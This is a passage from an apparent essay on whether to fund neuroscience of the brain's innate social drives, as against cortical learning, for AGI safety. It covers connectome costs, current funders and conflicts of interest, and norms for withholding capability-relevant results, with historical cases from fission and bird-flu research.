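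Both versions of the model assume that progress on one question has no effect on the other, although someone who understood cortical learning could infer more about drives from behaviour. The model also treats the question of drives as either solved or unsolved, and leaves out whether builders would use the answer.

### What the money could buy

Five kinds of research could speed up work on question B:

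| Research | Approximate cost | Time | What it would provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | $1 million per theorist | 5 years | Candidate rules for drives and ways to test them |
| Circuit perturbation in rodents | $5 million per drive | 5 years | Evidence of what a group of cells does and whether the animal finds it rewarding |
| Cell atlases | $500 million for a large NIH programme | 5 years | A list of cell types and their positions |
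| Recording and stimulation in patients | $4 million for 200 patients | Several years | Reports of feelings linked to places in the brain |
| Wiring diagrams of five small mammals' brains | $150 million | 5 years | Connections and some molecules, but no activity |

The figures for theory, perturbation and patients are rough guesses. They assume $200,000 per person per year, five people on each circuit project and $20,000 in extra costs for each patient who already has electrodes. The isolation circuit project involved 18 people, so some projects will cost more. At these prices, $150 million would pay for the five wiring diagrams or for 30 circuit projects.

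More atlases are probably not the best use of a small funder's money. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) committed $500 million to them in 2022, and NIMH's *Brain Cell Atlas* acknowledges that researchers have yet to fully integrate the data from its atlas programmes. Analysing existing data on the hypothalamus would be cheaper than collecting more.

Recordings in people are improving, but mostly outside the hypothalamus. Montojo describes in *From Discovery to Hope* (2026) how Nanthia Suthana's team records activity deep in people's brains while they walk around. In a small pilot study of severe post-traumatic stress disorder, the team identified activity in the amygdala that accompanied fear and traumatic memories, then programmed implants to respond to it. A similar study of shame or loneliness would need patients with electrodes near the hypothalamus, and few patients have them.

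#### The price of a wiring diagram

A connectome is a complete map of the connections between a brain's neurons. To make one, researchers usually cut a brain into slices less than 100 nanometres thick, photograph them with an electron microscope and have software trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, report that correcting the fruit fly's connectome took 33 person-years. They cite an estimate that correcting a mouse's would take 300,000 to a million person-years, which would account for more than 97 percent of the project's cost. Extrapolating by volume, they estimate that a human connectome would cost $20 trillion to $59 trillion.

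A newer method could eliminate most of the manual correction. Experimenters make each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, which acts as a barcode. They then swell the tissue in a gel until an ordinary light microscope can show fine detail. If two fragments of a neuron carry the same barcode, software can join them without human help. Mineault and colleagues cite an estimate that this could reduce the cost of a mouse connectome to $7 million, after $10 million for equipment, provided the barcodes eliminate human correction. They think a human connectome might become possible within ten years for less than $1 billion.

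More recent estimates for the mouse are higher. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, expect a cost of about $30 million. They propose a five-year, $150 million programme to map the brains of a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. A third of the money would go to equipment. They chose the species for their contrasting social lives. Naked mole-rats, for example, live in cooperative colonies. Experimenters could use a difference in wiring between a vole and a mouse to decide where to look for the basis of pair bonding.

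Nobody had come close to a complete mouse connectome when they wrote. The best-known mammalian maps cover about a cubic millimetre, and a mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres. In 2023 the NIH gave a group $33 million to map about 10 cubic millimetres around the mouse hippocampus in five years. A funder should therefore treat $30 million for a whole brain as a target.

A map of the human steering subsystem would be much cheaper than one of the whole human brain. The hypothalamus and brainstem together occupy about 30 cubic centimetres, roughly 60 times the volume of a mouse brain. At $7 million to $30 million per mouse brain, mapping them would cost about $420 million to $1.8 billion. Marblestone gave Patel a similar range, from hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars, for a package that also included a mouse and several other mammals.

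Even a perfect connectome, or map of the brain's wiring, wouldn't show how strong most connections are, how they change, or which circuits an animal finds rewarding. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm since 1986 and still can't fully predict its behaviour. A connectome would save experimenters years of tracing fibres, but they would still have to switch cells on and off to learn what those cells do.

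### Tools that help both sides

People disagree about whether connectomes would help answer question B more than question A. Byrnes argued in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023) that they would. A map of an adult cortex, like a list of a trained network's connection strengths, mostly records what was learned and gives only indirect evidence of the learning rule. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, evolution shaped the particular connections, so a map of them is close to a map of the evolved design. He also thinks neuroscientists have already published so much about cortical wiring that more would add little.

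Marblestone expects more from a map of the cortex. He told Patel that a connectome would constrain theories of learning in a huge number of ways. For example, it could help show whether the cortex uses something like backpropagation, and whether its frontal areas connect to auditory areas in the same way as to visual areas. If he is right, a connectome could rule out many wrong learning rules at once, which is what a theorist working on question A needs.

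Byrnes's argument is convincing for a single map of an adult brain, but less so for several maps, because comparing young and old animals, or trained and untrained ones, could show how learning changes the wiring. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* opposes most research on copying brains into computers, but allows a possible exception for connectomics that doesn't try to reverse-engineer the learning algorithm.

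In the toy model, a tool that doubled the speed of drive research would also have to make learning research about 2.4 times as fast to cancel the benefit. But the model only tracks which discovery comes first. If the tool doubled both speeds, P would fall from 0.69 to 0.66, while the average wait for a capable system would fall from 17 years to 9.5. A funder who looked only at the order would count this as an improvement, even though other safety researchers would have over seven fewer years to do their work.

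#### Region, tool and release

Choosing carefully which region to map is probably the best protection. Marblestone and Payne plan to release a pilot map of 10 cubic millimetres in the first year. That is roughly the size of a mouse's hypothalamus, so the pilot could map that region and leave out the cortex. To learn which cortical cells send signals there, researchers could trace the fibres back to their source without reconstructing the surrounding cortical circuits.

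The choice of recording tool also matters. Mineault and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons experimenters can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging. Over ten years, that is about a 4-fold increase with electrodes and a 76-fold increase with imaging. Standard imaging works best near the brain's surface, where the cortex is, and reaches the hypothalamus only through implanted lenses, so general support for faster imaging may help question A more. Mineault and colleagues think enough money could cut the doubling time for electrodes to two years, which would give a 32-fold increase in a decade. Electrodes can reach deep structures but also work in the cortex, so a funder could pay for probes and lenses designed for the hypothalamus and for experiments on social behaviour that use them.

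Static maps that identify cell types and receptors are safer to fund than methods for watching cortical synapses change during learning. This is because researchers need the maps to study innate drives, while the methods would directly help them work out how the cortex learns.

Funders have less control over the release of data than over its collection. NIMH's *BRAIN Initiative* describes eight public archives holding nearly 14 petabytes of data, and NIH policy expects researchers to share what they collect. Marblestone and Payne also promise open access. A private funder could ask a team to reconstruct the hypothalamus and release that data first, leaving the cortex for later, though whether to withhold results altogether is a harder question. Once raw images of the cortex are public, anyone with enough computing power can use them to reconstruct it, so it is much easier not to collect the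 images than to control their use after release.

### Who pays now

The largest public source of money for neuroscience tools in the United States is the NIH's BRAIN Initiative. It received $680 million in fiscal 2023, $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025 (NIH BRAIN Initiative, *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*). In 2026, a temporary fund rose to $195 million, bringing the total to about $430 million (The Transmitter, *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in bad NIH funding bill*). That fund has now ended, and without a replacement the budget would fall to about $235 million. For fiscal 2027, which began this October, 150 organisations asked for $468 million (The Transmitter, *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*). In June, a House committee approved an increase of just 0.2 percent for the NIH as a whole (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *House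 puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research, cuts CDC by $1 billion*).

Marblestone and Payne want Congress to fund their programme through the National Science Foundation. But The Transmitter's *Future unclear for U.S. federal funding of cognitive science* (2026) reports that by August the agency had published no new funding calls for its social and behavioural directorate.

A lot of private money has moved towards question A. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) announced over $1 billion from the Astera Institute for brain-inspired AGI in the next decade. At Numenta, Jeff Hawkins's company, George helped develop a theory of how the cortex learns. Astera (2025) had already promised more than $600 million for Doris Tsao's research on perception and cognition. McCaleb hopes that brain-inspired systems will be safer and easier to align, but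 neither announcement mentions social drives or the hypothalamus. In both, Astera promises to share the work openly. Astera employs Byrnes, and by his ratings it is putting far more money into minus-five-star research than into five-star research.

| Programme or field | Approximate amount per year | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| BRAIN Initiative, fiscal 2026 | $430 million | Tools and data for the whole brain |
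| Astera's AGI research | over $100 million | Building AI on principles taken from the brain |
| Astera's neuroscience research | over $60 million | Perception and cognition |
| Allen Institute's Brain Health programme | $29 million | Neurodegenerative disease |
| All AGI safety research, to 2024 | $150 million | Mostly language models and governance |
| AGI alignment research unrelated to language models | well under $1.5 million | Includes Byrnes's kind of theory |

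The last two rows come from a tally that Byrnes cites and his own guess at his subfield's share. The Allen Institute's figure is an average of the $400 million over 14 years that Rice (2026) reports in *Allen Institute Launches $400M Brain Health Accelerator*.

Astera's two programmes together receive at least 100 times as much money as that entire subfield. Ordinary biomedical funders pay for most circuit research, so the cortex doesn't necessarily get 100 times as much as the hypothalamus. For example, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute has long supported Catherine Dulac and David Anderson, whose laboratories study social behaviour in mice.

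#### Measuring the split

Cannell's figure of 90 percent or more for the cortex was an impression, and so is Byrnes's stronger claim that almost all of the best researchers with a talent for AI study the cortex, striatum or cerebellum. A fair comparison would have to allow for size, since the hypothalamus makes up less than 1 percent of the human brain and its share of research could easily exceed its share of brain volume. It would also have to separate research on social drives from the much larger literature on hunger.

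A funder could get a decent estimate cheaply by having two readers independently classify a random sample of 500 grants from the NIH's public database. The readers would record which brain region each grant studies and whether it addresses question A, question B or neither. If 5 percent addressed question B, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points. At ten minutes per grant, each reader would need about 83 hours.

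#### Who benefits from the advice

Several people who recommend this research would gain from it. Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, a non-profit that sets up temporary research organisations, and Payne runs one of them, E11 Bio, which develops the barcoding method. Both also helped write *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, so its optimistic account of barcoding isn't independent of theirs. Marblestone also wrote the essay in Asterisk. Byrnes gives his top rating to a programme he works on.

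They are open about these connections, and people who know a field well often work in it. But before paying $150 million, a funder should get a cost estimate from connectomics specialists who would receive none of the money. The source of funding could also change the purpose of the work. E11 Bio has relied on philanthropy so far, but Marblestone told Patel that companies might attract investors by linking connectomes to AI. Those investors would probably care more about how the cortex learns than about why voles form pairs.

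Researchers face a similar problem with conventional grants, and Byrnes advises them not to reshape a safety project to please an ordinary science funder. He explored such compromises early on, and thinks blogging in his spare time was far more useful than working full-time on the best one he found would have been.

### Reasons to spend the money elsewhere

Powerful AI may arrive too soon for this research to matter. Marblestone accepts that connectomes won't be much use if it arrives in the next few years, but he guesses it will take closer to ten. At the starting rates in the toy model, researchers have a 22 percent chance of working out the brain's innate drives within ten years, and doubling their speed raises it to 39 percent. In the five-step version, the chances are 1 percent and 11 percent. Someone who expects powerful AI within five years should prefer theory, or experiments that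 are nearly finished, to a new mapping programme.

Language models could also make the cortical algorithm irrelevant. Suppose AGI of another kind arrives at a rate of 1/10 a year. The chance that a brain-like system comes before both that AGI and knowledge of the drives is then only 0.27. Doubling drive research lowers this chance to 0.23, a reduction of 4 percentage points instead of 17. The research might still help people design rewards for other kinds of AI, but that benefit is harder to predict.

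Medical funders may pay for some of this work anyway. Marblestone and Payne mention autism, depression and binge eating as reasons to map these circuits, and the success of obesity drugs has made the hypothalamus commercially interesting. If medical funders would eventually have paid for 60 percent of a $10 million project, a safety funder that pays for all of it adds only $4 million of research, although it may get the results sooner. Medical funders are less likely to pay for studies of why healthy animals enjoy helping each other, or for comparisons with naked mole-rats, so safety money would make more difference there.

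Other safety research may be a better use of money than the proposed connectome programme, which would cost $150 million, as much as a year of AGI safety research in Byrnes's tally. The same money would employ 150 safety researchers for five years at $200,000 a year each. Byrnes gives five stars to three other research programmes, including one on how an AI should extend a concept such as helpfulness to unusual cases. But his subfield is so small that $2 million a year would more than double it. Spending that much on theory and a few experiments is considerably easier to justify than starting with the connectome.

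### When to continue and when to stop

A first grant of about $10 million could show whether a larger programme deserves support. It might pay for one circuit project, two theorists and a $3 million pilot map at a laboratory that already has the microscopes. The funder could then decide in stages:

1. After one year, the mapping team should have released a map of a mouse hypothalamus and reported how many hours of human correction it needed. If barcoding hasn't greatly reduced those hours, a whole-brain programme should wait.
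2. After two years, analysts who haven't seen the published results should be able to find known connections in the map, such as those from reunion neurons to isolation neurons. If they miss most of them, the remaining money should go to perturbation experiments.
3. Before the funder commits to whole brains, independent specialists should estimate the cost. If the first mouse would cost more than $100 million, the same money could pay for 20 circuit projects.
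4. After five years, the theorists should have written a reward function for at least one social drive and used it to predict which of two unfamiliar situations mice will work for. Getting 15 of 20 such choices right would happen by luck only about 2 percent of the time. If they can't do this for any drive, the funder should stop expanding the programme.

Some events should change the plan at any stage. If theorists start using the maps to choose between cortical learning rules, the funder should stop paying for any part that includes the cortex. If a small cortical model begins to learn far more efficiently than ordinary machine learning, there may be only a few years left, so the funder should end the long mapping projects and pay people to turn the best existing sketches of sympathy and approval into code that builders can test.

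## Deciding what to publish about cortical learning

Research on how the cortex learns will go on even if a funder declines to pay for it, so whoever finds part of the answer has to decide whether to publish it. Byrnes wishes people would stop working out the details of the brain's learning algorithms until safety research is further along. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 15. Conclusion*, he gives this work minus five stars, saying that people should learn whether and how they can use brain-like AGI safely "long before we develop and proliferate the capability to build one". He leaves such details out of his own series.

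He still describes the brain's learning in outline, including the trained predictors in his account of sympathy, because nobody could follow his argument about drives otherwise. He tries to withhold only what an engineer would need.

### Groups that withhold results

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI alignment, adopted a stricter rule. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most of its results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Its director, Nate Soares, argued that the consequences of a basic insight are very hard to foresee. For example, interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that rounding errors can't go unnoticed. It makes computers more reliable but no faster, so publishing it doesn't risk speeding up AI. Probability theory doesn't by itself let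 anyone write a program that recognises cats, but researchers relied on it when they invented machine learning. A new insight about alignment could turn out like either one. Soares also reported that researchers thought more freely in closed meetings, where they didn't have to check an idea for danger before mentioning it.

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought the group's secrecy policy would at least produce evidence about the effects of such policies. In its charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less.

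Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which Byrnes commented on in draft, sets out a more detailed procedure. An infohazard is information that could do harm if it spread, and Conjecture, an AI safety company, worries mainly about ideas that would bring AGI sooner. Staff may discuss a secret project only with named individuals and a private project only with named groups. One coordinator knows about all these projects. A private project can be made public only if every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. Staff also may not reveal the company's interest in a published method for training networks faster, because this would draw attention to the method.

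Conjecture limits the number of people who know a secret because small risks add up. If each of 30 people has a 99 percent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.99³⁰, or 74 percent. At 95 percent each it falls to 21 percent, and at 90 percent to 4 percent.

### The unilateralist's curse

Scientists who care only about the common good will still tend to publish too much if each decides alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several laboratories have found the same learning rule, and that publishing it would be harmful, with a true value of −1. Each laboratory estimates this value with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. The chance that a given laboratory makes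 this mistake is p = 0.16, and the chance that at least one of N laboratories does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

This comes to about 50 percent for four laboratories and 82 percent for ten. The most optimistic laboratory decides for everyone, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest several remedies. The laboratories could discuss the decision, though that may spread the information they are worried about. They could also vote. With five laboratories, the chance of harmful publication is 58 percent if each acts alone and 3 percent if all follow the majority. If they can't communicate, each can demand stronger evidence that publishing is good. In one version of the model, a laboratory should publish only if its estimate of the value of publishing is above 0.54 when two laboratories have the result, and above 1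 when four do.

A vote among people who could build the system would leave out anyone who avoided the field because they thought it was dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem but don't resolve it. The problem matters here because people who share Byrnes's worry are unlikely to have spent years studying cortical learning.

Giving everyone a veto reverses the unilateralist's curse. If publication would be worth +1 and five people judge it independently, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one will block it. Conjecture requires unanimous agreement, so its policy favours secrecy, although discussion within a project may change some minds. The policy is reasonable when publication could do permanent harm and a delay would do little harm, but it would be a bad one for research on social drives, where delay is the main danger.

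Bostrom and his coauthors also consider the objection that mavericks have often been right. For example, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among colleagues with access to them. Bostrom and his coauthors reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that a wider group might have supported Ellsberg.

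### Who gains from a publication

Whether publishing a result does more harm than good depends partly on who can use it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, compare how much a publication helps people who would misuse a technology with how much it helps people trying to prevent misuse. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because programmers can fix it within weeks and send the fix to every user. Publishing a centrifuge design helps a country make a nuclear weapon but doesn't help its neighbours build better shelters against one.

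People who build a brain-like AGI could cause harm without malice. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe extend their argument to people who cause harm through negligence or because they put other goals first. The remedy in such cases may be to fix the technology, and they suggest delaying publication until that is done. For a cortical learning algorithm, the fix would be a safe reward function, which might take decades, so in this respect the algorithm is more like the centrifuge than the software flaw.

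The people who gain most from a publication can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Large AI companies are probably in this zone for cortical learning, because they have the engineers and computers to test a new learning rule but do little neuroscience.

Scientists often say that someone else will publish anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe think they should ignore this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a group somewhere works out the cortical learning rule every two years on average, and a share q of these groups publish. The average wait for the first publication is then

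2/q years

If one group in ten stays silent, the wait rises from 2 years to 2.2. It rises to 4 years if half stay silent and to 20 if nine in ten do. A few silent laboratories therefore add little delay, and a long delay requires nearly all of them to stay silent. Shevlane and Dafoe's question is thus the right one for a journal or a scientific society, but a laboratory that can't influence the others still needs to know how much delay its own silence would add.

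### Fission and bird flu

Physicists faced this choice in early 1939, soon after German chemists reported splitting uranium atoms. Leo Szilard asked colleagues in several countries not to publish findings on whether fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway in March and April. Two days after the April paper appeared, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German military about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

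Withholding results was more successful in 1940. Physicists at Columbia University kept back a measurement showing that graphite absorbed few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Gregory Breit then persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which could delay them until after the war. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite that was probably impure and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. German physicists relied on scarce heavy water instead and never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. American secrecy may have contributed to this failure, but some historians think German officials knew that purer graphite might work and judged it too expensive.

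The silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov. In 1942 he noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

The secrecy protected the American bomb project and did nothing to stop it. An AI company that hid a cortical learning rule while using it to build a product would likewise be protecting its own project. Fear of a rival can also end restraint. Bostrom and colleagues describe how Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that a chain reaction was possible and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues in Britain because he feared a German bomb. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

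Biologists faced a similar decision in 2011, after teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. That December, a US biosecurity board advised *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. But officials couldn't find a workable way to give those details only to scientists who needed them, and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, the board reversed its advice, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June. The dispute still led flu researchers to pause such experiments for about a year, and the US government introduced closer review of similar work.

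By the time the board gave its advice, the teams had finished the experiments and submitted the papers. In 1974, American biologists acted at an earlier stage, agreeing to suspend certain experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Bostrom and colleagues note that the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines. But it lasted less than a year, and the field was small. Far more people work on learning algorithms, and anyone with a computer can test one.

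### Five questions about a result

Before giving a talk or posting a preprint, a laboratory could ask:

1. Does the result mainly help answer question A, how the brain learns, or question B, what it rewards?
2. Who could use it but probably couldn't have discovered it?
3. How soon would someone else publish it?
4. Can the laboratory publish the part that helps safety or medicine without the rest?
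5. Who should see it first?

In one hypothetical result, a laboratory discovers the rule that the mouse visual cortex uses for credit assignment, which means working out which of many connections contributed to an error. A simulated network using this rule learns from a tenth as many images as one trained by backpropagation. In a second hypothetical result, another laboratory finds hypothalamic neurons that become active when a distressed cagemate calms down. Mice will press a lever to activate these neurons, and a predictor in the amygdala learns which sights and sounds should activate them.

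| | Credit-assignment rule | Reward circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Question A or B | A | Almost entirely B |
| Main users | Companies that train large networks | Other laboratories, and later the builders of a brain-like AGI |
| Time until others publish | Perhaps 1 to 3 years | Perhaps 5 years or more |
| What the laboratory can separate | Medical findings, but probably not the raw recordings | Details of how the predictor changes its synapses |
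| First readers | Three outside advisers | Groups that can repeat the experiment |

The laboratory with the credit-assignment rule should wait, perhaps six months at first, while it consults a learning theorist, a safety researcher and a neuroscientist who is skeptical of the concern. The theorist may find that the rule, like many promising ones, fails on anything larger than small images, so publishing it would do little harm. If most of the advisers think publishing the rule is dangerous, the laboratory could withhold it for a year and then ask again. Releasing the recordings without the formula might not be much safer, because others could use AI agents to search the data for the rule. Competitors would learn where to look even from an announcement of a tenfold improvement.

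The laboratory with the reward circuit should publish quickly and include pseudocode for the reward function. Someone could reverse its sign and build a machine that enjoyed distress, but nobody could make much use of the circuit without a capable learner. Every year of delay would leave others less time to check the result in monkeys and people. If the laboratory had also measured exactly how the predictor's synapses change, it could leave those measurements out of the paper and put them through the same review as the credit-assignment rule.

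### The costs of silence

MIRI admitted in its announcement that secrecy would make it harder to recruit and evaluate researchers, get useful criticism and convince donors. Secrecy would hurt university scientists more, since a doctoral student with no publications has little to show an employer. A laboratory can post a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the manuscript, which won't impress many hiring committees but does protect its claim to a discovery. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but the laboratory can later use it to prove that the manuscript existed when the hash was posted.

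People also disagree about what is dangerous. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack* describes this problem among effective altruists, a community that tries to work out how to do the most good. Even its senior professionals have different thresholds for what counts as an infohazard, so newcomers struggle to learn what they may discuss. Neuroscientists would probably have more trouble, because few think of their work as hazardous.

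A secrecy policy can also give developers an excuse to hide evidence of risk. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* compares AI developers with tobacco, drug and chemical companies, and warns that they may have incentives to hide or distort such evidence. A policy on cortical learning should therefore restrict instructions for building a capable system, but never evidence that a system is dangerous. Conjecture applies its policy only to AGI capabilities and excludes information that would merely embarrass the company.

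A scientific objection is that nobody can understand drives without understanding the learner they train. Byrnes himself calls questions A and B only "more-or-less" independent. Experimenters worked out much of the mouse's isolation circuit without knowing how the cortex learns, but the objection is stronger for guilt and pride because they depend on learned concepts. Even for these, a researcher probably needs to know what trains a predictor and when it learns, but often not the exact rule for changing its synapses.

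Medicine also depends on cortical research. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave such benefits out of their framework but say these can outweigh an increase in misuse. Treatments for epilepsy or stroke rarely need a learning algorithm that an engineer could run, so a laboratory can usually publish the medical findings separately. If it can't, and particular patients would benefit soon, the case for publishing everything is much stronger than one based on a general hope of medical progress.

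Finally, publishing an algorithm gives safety researchers time to study it before it becomes powerful. Until AI companies have the learning rule, a laboratory could get much of this benefit by showing it to a few safety researchers under a written agreement. Once several companies have it, secrecy mostly keeps it from the people trying to make it safe, so the laboratory should publish it.

### Whether anyone has withheld an important insight

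Outsiders don't know whether any of these policies has kept an important discovery from being published. Under Conjecture's policy, people who don't need to know ideally shouldn't learn even how many secret projects exist. MIRI wrote in late 2020 that the research it had mostly kept private had largely failed, and by the time it published *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* it was turning towards policy and outreach. That suggests it had no hidden solution to alignment, but some of its private ideas might still have helped others build more capable AI if it had published them.

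A researcher who withholds an idea may not know its value. Most new learning rules disappoint at scale, and she can't test hers at scale without bringing it closer to use. If another group later publishes the same idea, it will be hard to tell whether they found it independently. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* points out that hearing a secret can nudge people towards a line of research that leads them back to it. They may then sincerely believe that they discovered it themselves and are free to share it.

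An anonymous survey could estimate how many researchers think they have withheld something. Each respondent would privately toss a coin, answer yes on heads, and answer truthfully on tails, so a yes would not reveal whether that person had withheld anything. If 56 percent answered yes, about 12 percent of respondents would have withheld something, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.56. To find out whether the withheld ideas mattered, researchers could deposit dated, sealed descriptions of them with a trusted archive. Ten years later, the archive would compare the descriptions with what others had published since.
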